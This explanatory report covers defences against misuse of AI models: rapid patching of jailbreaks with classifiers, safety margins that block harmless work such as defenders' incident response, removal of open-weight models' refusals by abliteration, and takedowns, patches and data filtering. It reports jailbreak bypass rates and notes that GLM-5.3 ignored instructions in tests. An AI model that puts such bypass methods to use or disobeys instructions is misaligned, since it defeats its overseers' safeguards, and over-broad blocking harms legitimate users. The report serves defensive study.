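Suppose a researcher reports three prompts that get a model to help with ransomware. A classifier trained on those three alone might recognise little else, so the developer asks another language model to write hundreds of variants that use the same technique for different harmful requests. The developer trains the classifier on these variants and on ordinary harmless prompts, then tests it on kinds of variant it was not trained on, and on harmless traffic to see how much legitimate work it would block. After deploying the classifier, the developer watches for attacks that still get through and repeats the process.

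*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that this can work. The researchers tested six families of jailbreak against three models, including GPT-4o, each protected by an input classifier. They gave the defence one or more successful examples from each family, and a language model made about 1,000 attempts per family to generate similar ones. They measured how often new attacks succeeded, from the same families and from altered versions that had not been given to the defence.

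Of the five defences the researchers compared, retraining the input classifier on the generated variants worked best. With one real example per family, it cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 240-fold and that of altered versions more than 15-fold. The generated variants accounted for much of the improvement. Without them, the average success rate across both kinds of attack was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with all of them.

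Filters that looked for particular patterns of characters also worked well against familiar attacks, cutting their success rate more than 15-fold after one example, but they did much worse against altered versions. A developer can write such a filter quickly as a stopgap but should not rely on it for long.

The retrained classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. This comparison may slightly favour the retrained classifier, because the researchers drew harmless training and test prompts from the same collection of conversations, which the original classifier had probably never seen. They also wrote the altered attacks in advance, whereas real attackers can probe the new classifier and change their method until something works. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the defence adapts may design attacks around it.

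### What later classifiers added

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) bases its classifiers on a constitution, a set of written rules about what to allow and block, instead of on observed attacks. A language model turns these rules into many training examples. When a new danger appears, staff can rewrite the rules and generate new examples before anyone has collected many real attacks.

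This first system used one classifier for requests and another for answers, and attackers found ways to make an answer look harmless to a classifier that could not see the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. To reduce the computation needed, they added a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers the model produces internally while it writes. The probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

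In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system in the background on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This kind of trial, called a shadow deployment, lets a developer count false positives before users notice them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The original paper had reported 0.38% for the first system. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new architecture explains only a small part of the drop from 0.38%. The reduction in computing was much clearer, since the final system added only 3.5% as much as the older one.

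The final system also seems harder to break, though the evidence for this is weaker. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design in about 695,000 attempts, and one in the final system in about 198,000. At the older rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be luck. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight test questions in enough detail. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

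A patch can reduce the harm even from attacks that succeed. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks on the older system affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions. It fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Attackers who have to use such methods get worse answers, although the gap between the two figures suggests they could look for a method that reduces accuracy less.

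Developers also need to notice new attacks before they can generate variants of them. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that leading classifiers stopped as few as 12% of attacks from families missing from their training data. Its own classifier flags prompts unlike those in its training data, then trains on them. It flagged 96% of the unfamiliar attacks and reached a 100% block rate on the new attacks after a median of two updates, half as many as Llama Guard, a widely used classifier, needed. Unusual prompts are often harmless, so developers would still need to check the flagged prompts before training on them.

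Anthropic combined several of these ideas for Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers. It collected harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and repeatedly added new attacks from automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks the model carries out as an agent, because these would make large-scale abuse possible.

### Why the time to patch matters

Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours. It trains them on jailbreaks that its classifiers catch, people post online, or outsiders submit for a reward. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets if they are cheap enough for an amateur attacker to afford. If the patches work, each jailbreak gives its user only as many answers as the user can obtain and use before the next update.

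This number may be small even if the model answers in seconds. Someone trying to build a weapon has to buy materials and try things out between questions, so the example assumes that an amateur gains nothing from more than three answers a day. A tester with a universal jailbreak could ask the model every question on the test list in an afternoon, which would make the patches look useless. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest that during tests the developer patch after 24 hours or three successful answers, whichever comes first. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can make several variants of each one and give them to different testers, so the result depends less on luck.

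Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers, can use three a day, and takes 30 hours to find each new jailbreak. Testers took 30 hours to find the one serious weakness in Cunningham and colleagues' final system. The other two figures are illustrative.

| Time from first use to patch | Useful answers per jailbreak | Jailbreaks needed | Time spent finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3 | 20 | 600 hours |
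| 1 week | 21 | 3 | 90 hours |
| 30 days | 60 (all that the attacker needs) | 1 | 30 hours |

Daily patching makes the attacker do 20 times as much work as monthly patching, assuming that every patch forces the attacker to start again. If the attacker could get past each patch with two hours of changes to the old jailbreak, daily patching would require only 68 hours of work in total. The developer also has to notice the jailbreak before it can patch it. If noticing it takes six days, a developer that then patches within 24 hours is in the position shown in the second row.

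If the risk rises towards an unacceptable level, the developer in the example has a month to lower it by improving the safeguards or restricting access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated all the safeguards. The risk took three months to exceed the limit, because attackers still needed time to carry out their projects. The researchers chose the inputs for illustration and assumed that the jailbreak would not attract more attackers, which seems optimistic if it became famous.

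Their argument covers amateurs who would need weeks of help, but not attacks that need only a few answers, because those could cause harm before any patch arrived. Peng and colleagues likewise say that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can cause serious harm. For those hazards, the developer has to block requests even when it is not sure they are harmful.

### The safety margin and what it costs

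Anthropic sets the classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request has to look very safe to get through. It calls this a safety margin. The margin also protects against minor jailbreaks, which unlock only requests that fall inside it. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger margin than any of its earlier models, covering a large share of what it classes as low-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or looking for flaws that other tools can already find.

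The drawbacks of a wide margin are easy to underestimate because malicious requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 (one in 10,000) are malicious and 9,999,000 are harmless. The table compares a narrow margin with a wide one, using invented detection rates. The narrow margin's false positive rate is set at 0.05%, similar to the flag rate in Anthropic's trial.

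| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests blocked | 950 (95%) | 990 (99%) |
| Malicious requests that get through | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 5,000 (0.05%) | About 50,000 (0.5%) |
| Share of blocked requests that are malicious | 16% | 2% |

The wide margin stops 40 more malicious requests a day but also blocks about 45,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 1,100 for each additional malicious request. This tradeoff would be poor if the 40 requests sought help with minor vandalism, but it could be very good if any of them might lead to a biological weapon. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model improves the tradeoff, since most of the 45,000 harmless requests still get a useful answer.

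Even with the narrow margin, most of the blocked requests in this example come from innocent people. A developer that banned every user after one blocked request would therefore ban far more innocent users than attackers. This is a good reason to wait for repeated suspicious requests before suspending an account, as Clymer and colleagues propose.

People can also confuse the share of requests blocked with the share of sessions interrupted. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief described this as a false positive rate of roughly 5%, but Anthropic's figure counts sessions, not requests, and includes sessions in which the safeguards were right to trigger. If each request independently had a 0.05% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 5% of sessions with 100 requests would be interrupted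 at least once. A very low error rate per request can therefore still annoy people who use a model for long coding tasks.

### How Anthropic loosened Fable's safeguards

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, which let it release the model weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a more precise classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then narrowed the block. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They generated new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked dangerous requests.

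In the company's tests, the update, announced on 7 August, cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help users interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so professional researchers gained much less.

The August announcement said that 85% fewer biology requests were being sent to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later applied the same figure to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The difference matters because a classifier that became less sensitive would also send fewer requests to the weaker model. To show that the classifier had become more accurate, Anthropic would need to publish how many dangerous requests the classifier missed before and after the change, which neither announcement does.

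Fable 5.1 followed in September with changes to the cyber safeguards. Anthropic said the changes reduced false positives by 60%, and also described this as about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool. Part of the reduction came from a new rule that lets anyone use the model to find flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not to write exploits for them. Anthropic still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to have only the compiled version.

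The June patch had blocked much the same kind of work, although Anthropic considered that work routine and defensive. The September rules fit that view better. A patch released under pressure can be much broader than the hazard requires, so developers should review emergency patches once the pressure has passed.

There is better evidence that the cyber changes did not weaken protection against serious misuse. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially all the examples in its test of harmful cyber requests. Fable 5.1 was about as hard to break as Fable 5 for an automated attacker allowed up to 400 calls to the model per task. The testing company Gray Swan used its own automated attacker on 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful information on only two, both borderline.

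The remaining safeguards measurably reduce Fable 5.1's performance. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights but looser safeguards, so comparing the two models isolates the effect of the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, even though Opus 4.8 took over the cybersecurity tasks that the safeguards blocked.

### How patches fail

The most common failure is probably a patch that is too narrow. A developer that blocks the reported prompts and then tests the patch on the same prompts will get an excellent result even if variants still work. The rate of over 99% for Fable 5's new classifier has this limitation. A more informative test would give the patched model to people who know the old jailbreak and measure how long they take to get it working again.

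A patch can also weaken older protections, because a classifier trained mainly on new attacks may become worse at recognising old ones. After *AdaptiveGuard*'s classifier adapted to new jailbreaks, its F1 score on the original kinds of prompt was 85%, compared with 80% for Llama Guard after the same process. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Developers can reduce this loss by mixing old attacks into each round of training. Before releasing each new version, they should also run every known attack against it, as 0DIN does with other companies' models.

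New versions of the model carry the same risk. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmfully to about 5.3% of the harmful requests in Anthropic's single-turn tests, and Fable 5 to about 3.1%. With the chat application's system prompt, the two models' rates were almost equal. A developer that tested only its own application would have missed the difference, which could affect businesses that use the API. Anthropic ran these tests without its classifiers and other live safeguards, so the risk to those businesses was probably lower.

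Overly broad safeguards can hinder the people who defend computer systems. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5's safeguards sent his routine work on detecting and investigating attacks to the weaker model. The practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief had the same problem with ordinary terms like "CVE", the standard label for a publicly known software flaw. Both accounts are anecdotal, but Anthropic lists incident response as a harmless use, so these were errors even by its own standards. Attackers can switch to a model with weak safeguards, but a defender whose employer has approved only one model may have no alternative.

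Anthropic's main answer is to give verified defenders a version with fewer restrictions. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software and plans to expand the company's verification programme. Verification lets the developer keep a wide safety margin on the public version without blocking professionals, but it works only for people who apply before they need it, so a small company that discovers a network break-in on a Saturday night will probably have to use the public version.

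Finally, a patch may not reach everyone. Fable 5.1 included a fix for a known method of distillation, which means training another model on a model's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic applied the fix only to API accounts opened on or after the release date, because it would have broken some existing customers' software. Existing accounts will get it with future models. This may be reasonable for a gradual threat such as copying, but anyone who already had an account can still use the method on Fable 5.1. For a jailbreak that gives serious help with weapons, the developer should patch every account immediately, even if that breaks some customers' software.

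Probes make it harder to cover every version. Unlike a separate classifier, a probe reads the internal numbers of one model, so the developer has to train a new one for each version and install it wherever that version runs, including on partners' clouds. A developer that still offers four versions through three clouds has up to twelve installations to update and check.

The developer also needs records of what people do after the patch, or it may not notice that attackers have found a way round it. Anthropic stores customers' data for 30 days for this purpose, but its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a new system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud and runs automated checks there. By default, the customer will do any human review. Until that system is ready, some customers can use the models without having any data stored. Live classifiers still check their requests, but if one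 of these customers finds a variant that the classifiers miss, Anthropic will have no stored requests to search for it later.

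## Removing, replacing and repairing open-weight models

The developer of a hosted model can patch it for every customer or return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but the developer of an open-weight model can change only the files on its own download page. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes such models as having "no undo button". Developers, hosting sites and cloud companies can still make a dangerous version harder to find, or give users a reason to switch to a safer one. But an attacker who already has the weights can ignore these measures, so the strongest precautions are those a developer takes before its next release.

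### Why nobody can recall the copies

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep it on a disk, pass it on privately or upload it under another name. Casper and colleagues note that these models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes across several countries. This makes it hard even to find out how far a model has spread.

Modified copies of a model are harder to trace than exact ones. Many users quantize a model, rounding its weights to save space. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the files to about a quarter of their size, usually with a modest loss of quality. Others merge two related models by combining their weights. A hosting site can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but quantizing or merging changes the fingerprint while leaving most of the model's abilities intact.

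A model's safeguards are much easier to remove than its abilities. Anyone running the model can leave out its safety classifier and can remove its refusals without further training. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and his colleagues discovered that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Removing that part, a technique called abliteration, makes the model much more likely to answer harmful requests.

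Abliteration used to take an expert, but Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, describes a free tool that can do it in a few minutes. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models at the time, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker reports that it hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as abliterated, uncensored or similar in July. Because the July count covers more labels, comparing it with the May count doesn't show growth. Neither count measures how capable the models are or how many people use them.

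The chief executive of an AI security company told NPR that a $400 laptop was enough to remove a model's refusals, but that can only be true of small models. Z.AI's GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open-weight models, needs at least 217 GB to run (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), far more than an ordinary laptop's memory. However, one person with the right hardware can remove the refusals and share the modified model with everybody else.

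GLM-5.3 also shows that a model's original refusals may offer little protection. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. According to Stokel-Walker, after the researchers removed the refusals, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but anyone with suitable hardware can repeat their tests because the weights are public.

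Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning for harmless purposes damaged safety training, and standard tests often failed to detect the damage. A company that adapts an open-weight model to answer questions about insurance may therefore end up with a less safe model than the one it downloaded.

### How WizardLM-2 spread after Microsoft deleted it

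In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2. Microsoft deleted it a few hours later because the team had "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test, which checks how readily a model produces abusive or offensive text. By then, several people had downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to Hugging Face and GitHub. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could effectively remove it from the internet.

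Few developers could react faster. Most of the hazards in this report are discovered weeks or months after release, when thousands of people may have copies. The deletion may also have encouraged some people to save the model while they could.

The WizardLM-2 case is less useful as evidence of harm, because Microsoft withdrew the model for lack of testing and nobody had shown that it was unusually dangerous. The people who re-uploaded it may have seen the missing test as a formality. They might have hesitated if Microsoft had announced that the model could help someone make a pathogen, but one person could still have made it available again.

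The mistake was easy to prevent. Before publishing weights, a developer can require a second employee to confirm that every test is complete. This check is more valuable for an open release than for a hosted service, because the developer of a hosted service can catch a missed test after launch and correct the problem.

### What a takedown still achieves

Taking down a model mainly affects people who would not search hard for it. Casual users tend to download whatever a search finds, and many programs fetch a model's weights automatically from its official page. If that page is removed, those programs stop working for new users, and their developers have to choose another model. Businesses also become less likely to start building on a model that its own developer has withdrawn.

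Removing a model's page can affect many people. Even if many of gpt-oss-120b's monthly downloads are repeats, removing its page would greatly reduce new users' access to it.

In a much larger removal, the image-sharing site Civitai changed its policy in May 2025 and deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people's appearance. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had uploaded some of the deleted models to Hugging Face. If 5,000 were uploaded there, about 90% of the deleted models did not reappear on that site. Most of them probably had few users who cared enough to save them. A famous language model would have many more such users, so somebody would almost certainly keep it available.

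A takedown has little effect on determined attackers, who can get the model from a private archive or another country. It may delay a professional criminal group by only an afternoon. It also inconveniences researchers who need the weights to study the hazard, although the developer can send them copies privately. A takedown is most worthwhile soon after release, or when the people likely to cause harm are impulsive amateurs.

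### What hosting sites forbid and what they remove

Hugging Face's rules give it wide powers to act against models on its platform. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, from the policy tracker ConductAtlas, quotes a ban on content designed to damage systems, gain unauthorised access to them or generate malicious code. Users must also take steps before uploading a model to reduce the risk that it could produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The company can suspend accounts that break the rules. ConductAtlas adds that Hugging Face can act case by case against models outside the listed categories, but that the policy does not define the criteria.

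The ban on hacking content depends on what a model is designed for, so it does not clearly apply to GLM-5.3, which Z.AI built as a general-purpose model, even if the model is good at hacking. An abliterated version is a harder case because its creator deliberately removed the refusals, but may have done so for security research or to stop the model from rejecting harmless questions.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 described in its title as abliterated for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same user still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, which people could download after accepting certain conditions. Other users advertised similar models for offensive hacking, including one whose creators claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it removed one model and left the rest.

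If a platform removes only models with incriminating titles, uploaders will learn to choose less revealing ones. A more consistent policy would be to decide which abilities are too dangerous to distribute in models that don't refuse harmful requests, test the most popular modified models for those abilities, and apply the same decision to close copies. This would take staff and computing power, and according to Casper and colleagues, tracing modified copies to their source is an open technical problem.

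Moderation of image models appears weaker still. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's test of nine leading image tools on the platform. Seven would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt, and only 3% of the tools the watchdog examined had any moderation. These results concern a different kind of harm, but they suggest the written rules are a poor guide to what users can download.

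Hugging Face's policy also matters more than a typical website's because so many people get their models there. *'The planets aligned'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia confirmed a $12.9 billion deal to buy the company. Nvidia sells the hardware people run these models on, so it has a commercial reason to keep them easy to obtain. But it is also a large company with a reputation to protect, and governments can pressure it much more easily than they can pressure thousands of anonymous uploaders.

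### Cloud services, licences and corrected versions

Companies can discourage use of a dangerous model in several ways besides taking down its page. The table shows whom each measure is likely to affect.

| Measure | Who can take it | Whom it affects | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require users to accept conditions before downloading | Hosting site or uploader | People unwilling to identify themselves or accept the terms | Anyone who finds an unrestricted copy |
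| Stop offering the model as a cloud service | Cloud company | Businesses that want someone else to run the model | Anyone who runs the weights on their own or rented machines |
| Publish a corrected version | Developer | Users who update their software | Users who are satisfied with the old version, and attackers |
| Forbid dangerous uses in the licence | Developer | Established companies that could face a lawsuit | Anonymous users and people beyond the reach of the courts |

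Cloud companies have more influence over large models than small ones because few people own machines that can run the large ones. If the main providers stopped serving GLM-5.3, most businesses that use it through them would switch to another model. No large provider appears to have publicly refused to serve an open-weight model because of a newly discovered hazard. Even if one did, its customers could rent machines from it and install the weights themselves, and the provider normally does not inspect what they run.

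If the largest cloud providers refuse to host a model, smaller companies may see a business opportunity. Some customers could move to them, and these companies would then receive the suspicious requests that a large provider might have reported. *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (heise online, 2026) describes a start-up that makes money from models whose refusals it has removed. Such models can help security teams imitate attackers, but they also create new opportunities for misuse.

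Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.3 requires companies with annual revenue above $10 billion to undergo a security review before they offer the model to others as a service, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026). This covers the largest cloud providers, which usually have their own security teams, but exempts smaller companies, including the start-ups that are more likely to offer the model without safeguards.

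Licences also depend on enforcement. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people had used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. The prospect of breaching a contract will not deter a criminal. If a developer releases a new version under stricter terms, the old licence generally still applies to people who already have the old weights. Licences are more useful for giving legitimate companies a clear rule and a reason to install safeguards.

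Users who ignore a safety update may still install a faster or more capable model that includes the same fix. But a better model may also be more dangerous. In Z.AI's own figures, which Cornelißen reproduces, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2. A developer replacing a hazardous model should therefore improve what ordinary users care about, such as speed or writing quality, without making the model better at dangerous tasks.

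Even then, the correction does not automatically reach models that others have built on the old version. A company that fine-tuned the original on its own documents has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version, and an amateur who published a modified model two years ago may never do so. For these users, a small patch that works with the model they already have may be more practical.

### Patches for people who want them

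*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned prefix designed to patch models that have already been released. The vendor sends the prefix to customers as a small file, and the customers' software adds it to every input. For the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, the prefix contains roughly 200,000 numbers, about 0.003% as many as the model itself.

To make the patch, the vendor needs a safer model for the old one to imitate. The vendor first trains the prefix so that the old model reproduces the safer model's answers. Next, the vendor trains the patched model to prefer the safer of two answers to the same prompt, one from each model. Arif and colleagues discard pairs in which the two answers are about equally safe or even the safer one is too harmful. The vendor needs only the safer model's answers, so it can use a competitor's model through an API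 if the terms allow it.

The researchers tested patches for toxic language and gender bias as well as for harmful requests. On prompts likely to draw out toxic text, the patch substantially reduced toxicity in models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Aya families, while a plain instruction to generate safe responses helped only slightly. The patched models wrote about as fluently as the safer models they imitated. A model can unlearn toxicity and bias without losing useful knowledge, so these results are weak evidence that such a patch could suppress a dangerous ability.

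*Safety Direction Adapter* by Han and Takahashi (2026) addresses models that have lost some of their safety through fine-tuning. Its method is roughly the reverse of abliteration. It compares the internal activity of the original, safer model on different kinds of prompt, such as harmful and harmless ones. The difference gives a direction, a pattern of internal numbers associated with safe behaviour. The method turns this pattern into a small change to the weights, which users can add or remove without retraining.

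One patch can work on many models, because fine-tuned versions of the same original usually keep much of its internal structure. Han and Takahashi tested 14 small models from the Llama and Qwen families, and some larger ones, on 15 public benchmarks. They scored each model on refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, general knowledge and answering harmless requests. The last two scores matter because a patch that made a model refuse everything would score perfectly on the first two.

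Before the patch, the Llama models had lost an average of 4.2 points across the four scores compared with the official safety-trained version, and the patch restored about 2.3 of those points. On harmful requests, they had lost an average of 4.9 points and the patch added 8.5, which made them safer on average than the official version. These averages include one model that never received the official version's safety training. Without it, the average loss on harmful requests would be about 3.1 points. The Qwen models' main problem was excessive refusal, and the patch recovered only about 36% of their overall loss.

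Both patches could help a hospital or software company that wants a safer model but can't afford to retrain one. Anyone installing them should test the result, since the second method sometimes made a model safer but less useful. An attacker would not install either patch. If a developer built the change into the weights of its next download, an attacker could keep the old file or try to train the change away. Han and Takahashi do not claim that their patch would withstand someone with access to the weights. They also warn that publishing a safety direction could enable misuse, since closely related methods can remove refusals.

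### Releasing the weights in stages

A developer can stop a release only until it publishes the weights. In a staged release, it looks for hazards before that point. The developer might first give a few outside testers access, then offer the model to vetted partners, then open a monitored public API, and publish the weights only if no serious hazard has appeared. Özcan and colleagues want developers to decide on openness after assessing the risks, and to publish the weights only if there is credible evidence that they can control those risks.

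Z.AI followed a shortened version of this process with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. Only trusted partners had access at first, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). The company also launched a service that used the model to scan code for flaws, which gave defenders some early benefit. It published the weights on 28 August, after two extra weeks of safety evaluation.

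The two-week delay did not produce strong safeguards, judging by how easily Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in tests a month later. Two weeks may be enough to repeat a test or correct an obvious mistake, but not to prepare the companies whose software people might use Z.AI's model to attack. CERT/CC normally gives vendors 45 days to deal with a single flaw, and the model could help people find many.

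Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders more time. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted users found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before comparable models became widely available. Many of those flaws may have remained unpatched, but defenders had access to similar abilities for the more than four months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

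Early-stage testing also has to cover fine-tuned versions, so some outside testers should receive the weights, or at least permission to fine-tune the model without restrictions. The developer should also decide in advance which results would stop the release. Otherwise it may schedule the final stage around marketing plans, and the date will be difficult to move once customers are waiting.

One company's decision to stage its releases does not bind its competitors. Özcan and colleagues point out that another developer can freely publish the kind of model that the first company considers too dangerous to open. A cautious developer can still delay open access to such a model, but for how long depends on how far behind the least cautious capable developer is.

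### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusals are easy to remove because the hazardous knowledge is still in the model. A developer can try to avoid teaching the model that knowledge by removing documents that contain it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full data and others on filtered versions.

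Their filter had two stages, because closely checking hundreds of millions of documents would take too much computing power. First, a language model compiled a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 specialist biology documents. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, passed without further checks. A small classifier then identified which of the remaining documents were about dangerous topics. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

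The researchers compared a strict version of the filter with a milder one. The strict version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two listed terms, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the more specialised data used at the end. The milder version treated the main data the same way but used the classifier on the specialised data, so it removed only about 5% of that data. Both versions discarded some harmless biology, but the filtered models performed as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

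The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology, which indicate related knowledge but are themselves harmless. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, and the models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. An attacker would have to collect a large amount of specialist text and know how to train on it, which is a serious obstacle for an amateur.

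Filtering is a smaller obstacle for a well-funded group. The tested limit of 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion on which the researchers trained each model, so an attacker could go well beyond it at a tiny fraction of the original cost. An easier way around the filter is to supply the dangerous information directly, for instance through a search tool, because the filtered models could still use it. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful text, helped against this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents.

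Other attempts have had mixed results. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, and another in which it was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Differences between the filters may explain this, but developers often do not publish how much data they removed. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole scientific field. It works less well for a narrow topic within a field, which a model may be able to piece together from related material, or for general tendencies such as toxic language.

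Cyberattacks are likely to be a particularly difficult case because attacking a program takes much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing one. A developer could remove hacking tutorials from the training data, but a model that understands code well may work out many attacks anyway. Filtering might therefore have done little to limit GLM-5.3's hacking skills unless it also made the model worse at programming, one of its main selling points.

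Filtering also has to happen before training. If a developer discovers only after an expensive training run that the filter missed something, the fix is to train the model again. When people have already downloaded a hazardous model, filtering can only make the next model less dangerous.

### The case for publishing weights anyway

Supporters of open release argue that public weights let outsiders find problems the developer missed or chose not to disclose. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, which allowed independent researchers to study the safety of a nearly state-of-the-art model. Within about two months of GLM-5.3's release, CAISI, Anthropic and the security firm Irregular had all published assessments of it. None of them needed to sign a non-disclosure agreement with Z.AI to download the model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled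 tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, and repeatedly ignored instructions in other tests.

Outside scrutiny is less valuable when it comes too late to change the release. Vetted testers could have done much of the same work during the two weeks Z.AI held back the weights. But public release lets many more people examine the model, including critics whom a company would never choose as testers. A sensible compromise would be to let a wide range of testers examine the model before release and everyone else afterwards.

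Supporters also question how much harm open-weight models have caused. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). In Anthropic's tests, the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, nearly as many as the 56 by Mythos Preview. The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a serious attack can take longer than a month to prepare and discover. Investigators may also never learn which model attackers used, because a model run on the attackers' own machines leaves no logs with the developer.

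Outsiders can repair open-weight models as well as test them. Han and Takahashi, who work for a Japanese public research institute, patched Llama and Qwen models without needing permission from Meta or Alibaba. Outside repair is especially useful when the original developer has gone out of business or lost interest. Customers of a hosted model have to wait for the company that runs it to fix it.

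Perhaps the best argument for open weights is that nobody can suddenly take them away. The hospitals and companies that lost Fable 5 overnight in June 2026 would not have lost service if they had been running a downloaded model. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the popular abliteration tool, told NPR that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, existing power structures would become permanent. He is working to keep his tool available in case hosting sites remove abliterated models.

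An open-weight model can make its users independent of a supplier without having the most dangerous abilities. A hospital that wants a reliable program to summarise patients' records can use a model that is poor at hacking and knows little about pathogens. Independence is a weaker argument for open weights when the model can break into the hospital's computers, because the hospital would then depend on every other holder of the weights to use them responsibly.

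## Protecting likely targets when copies cannot be recalled

Hospitals and companies also have to defend themselves against models that other people have downloaded. Takedowns and voluntary patches do little to stop a determined attacker, but an attacker needs more than a model. A hacker needs a target with an unrepaired flaw, and someone with instructions for a biological weapon needs the materials. With enough time to prepare, potential victims can make such flaws harder to find, and suppliers can make the materials harder to get.

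### How society can adapt to a dangerous ability

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general approach, which is to find measures that still help after a dangerous ability has spread. Most safety measures instead change what a model can do or who may use it. The paper argues that these measures become less feasible as smaller groups learn to train advanced models, that they sometimes fail, and that they block useful work along with harmful work.

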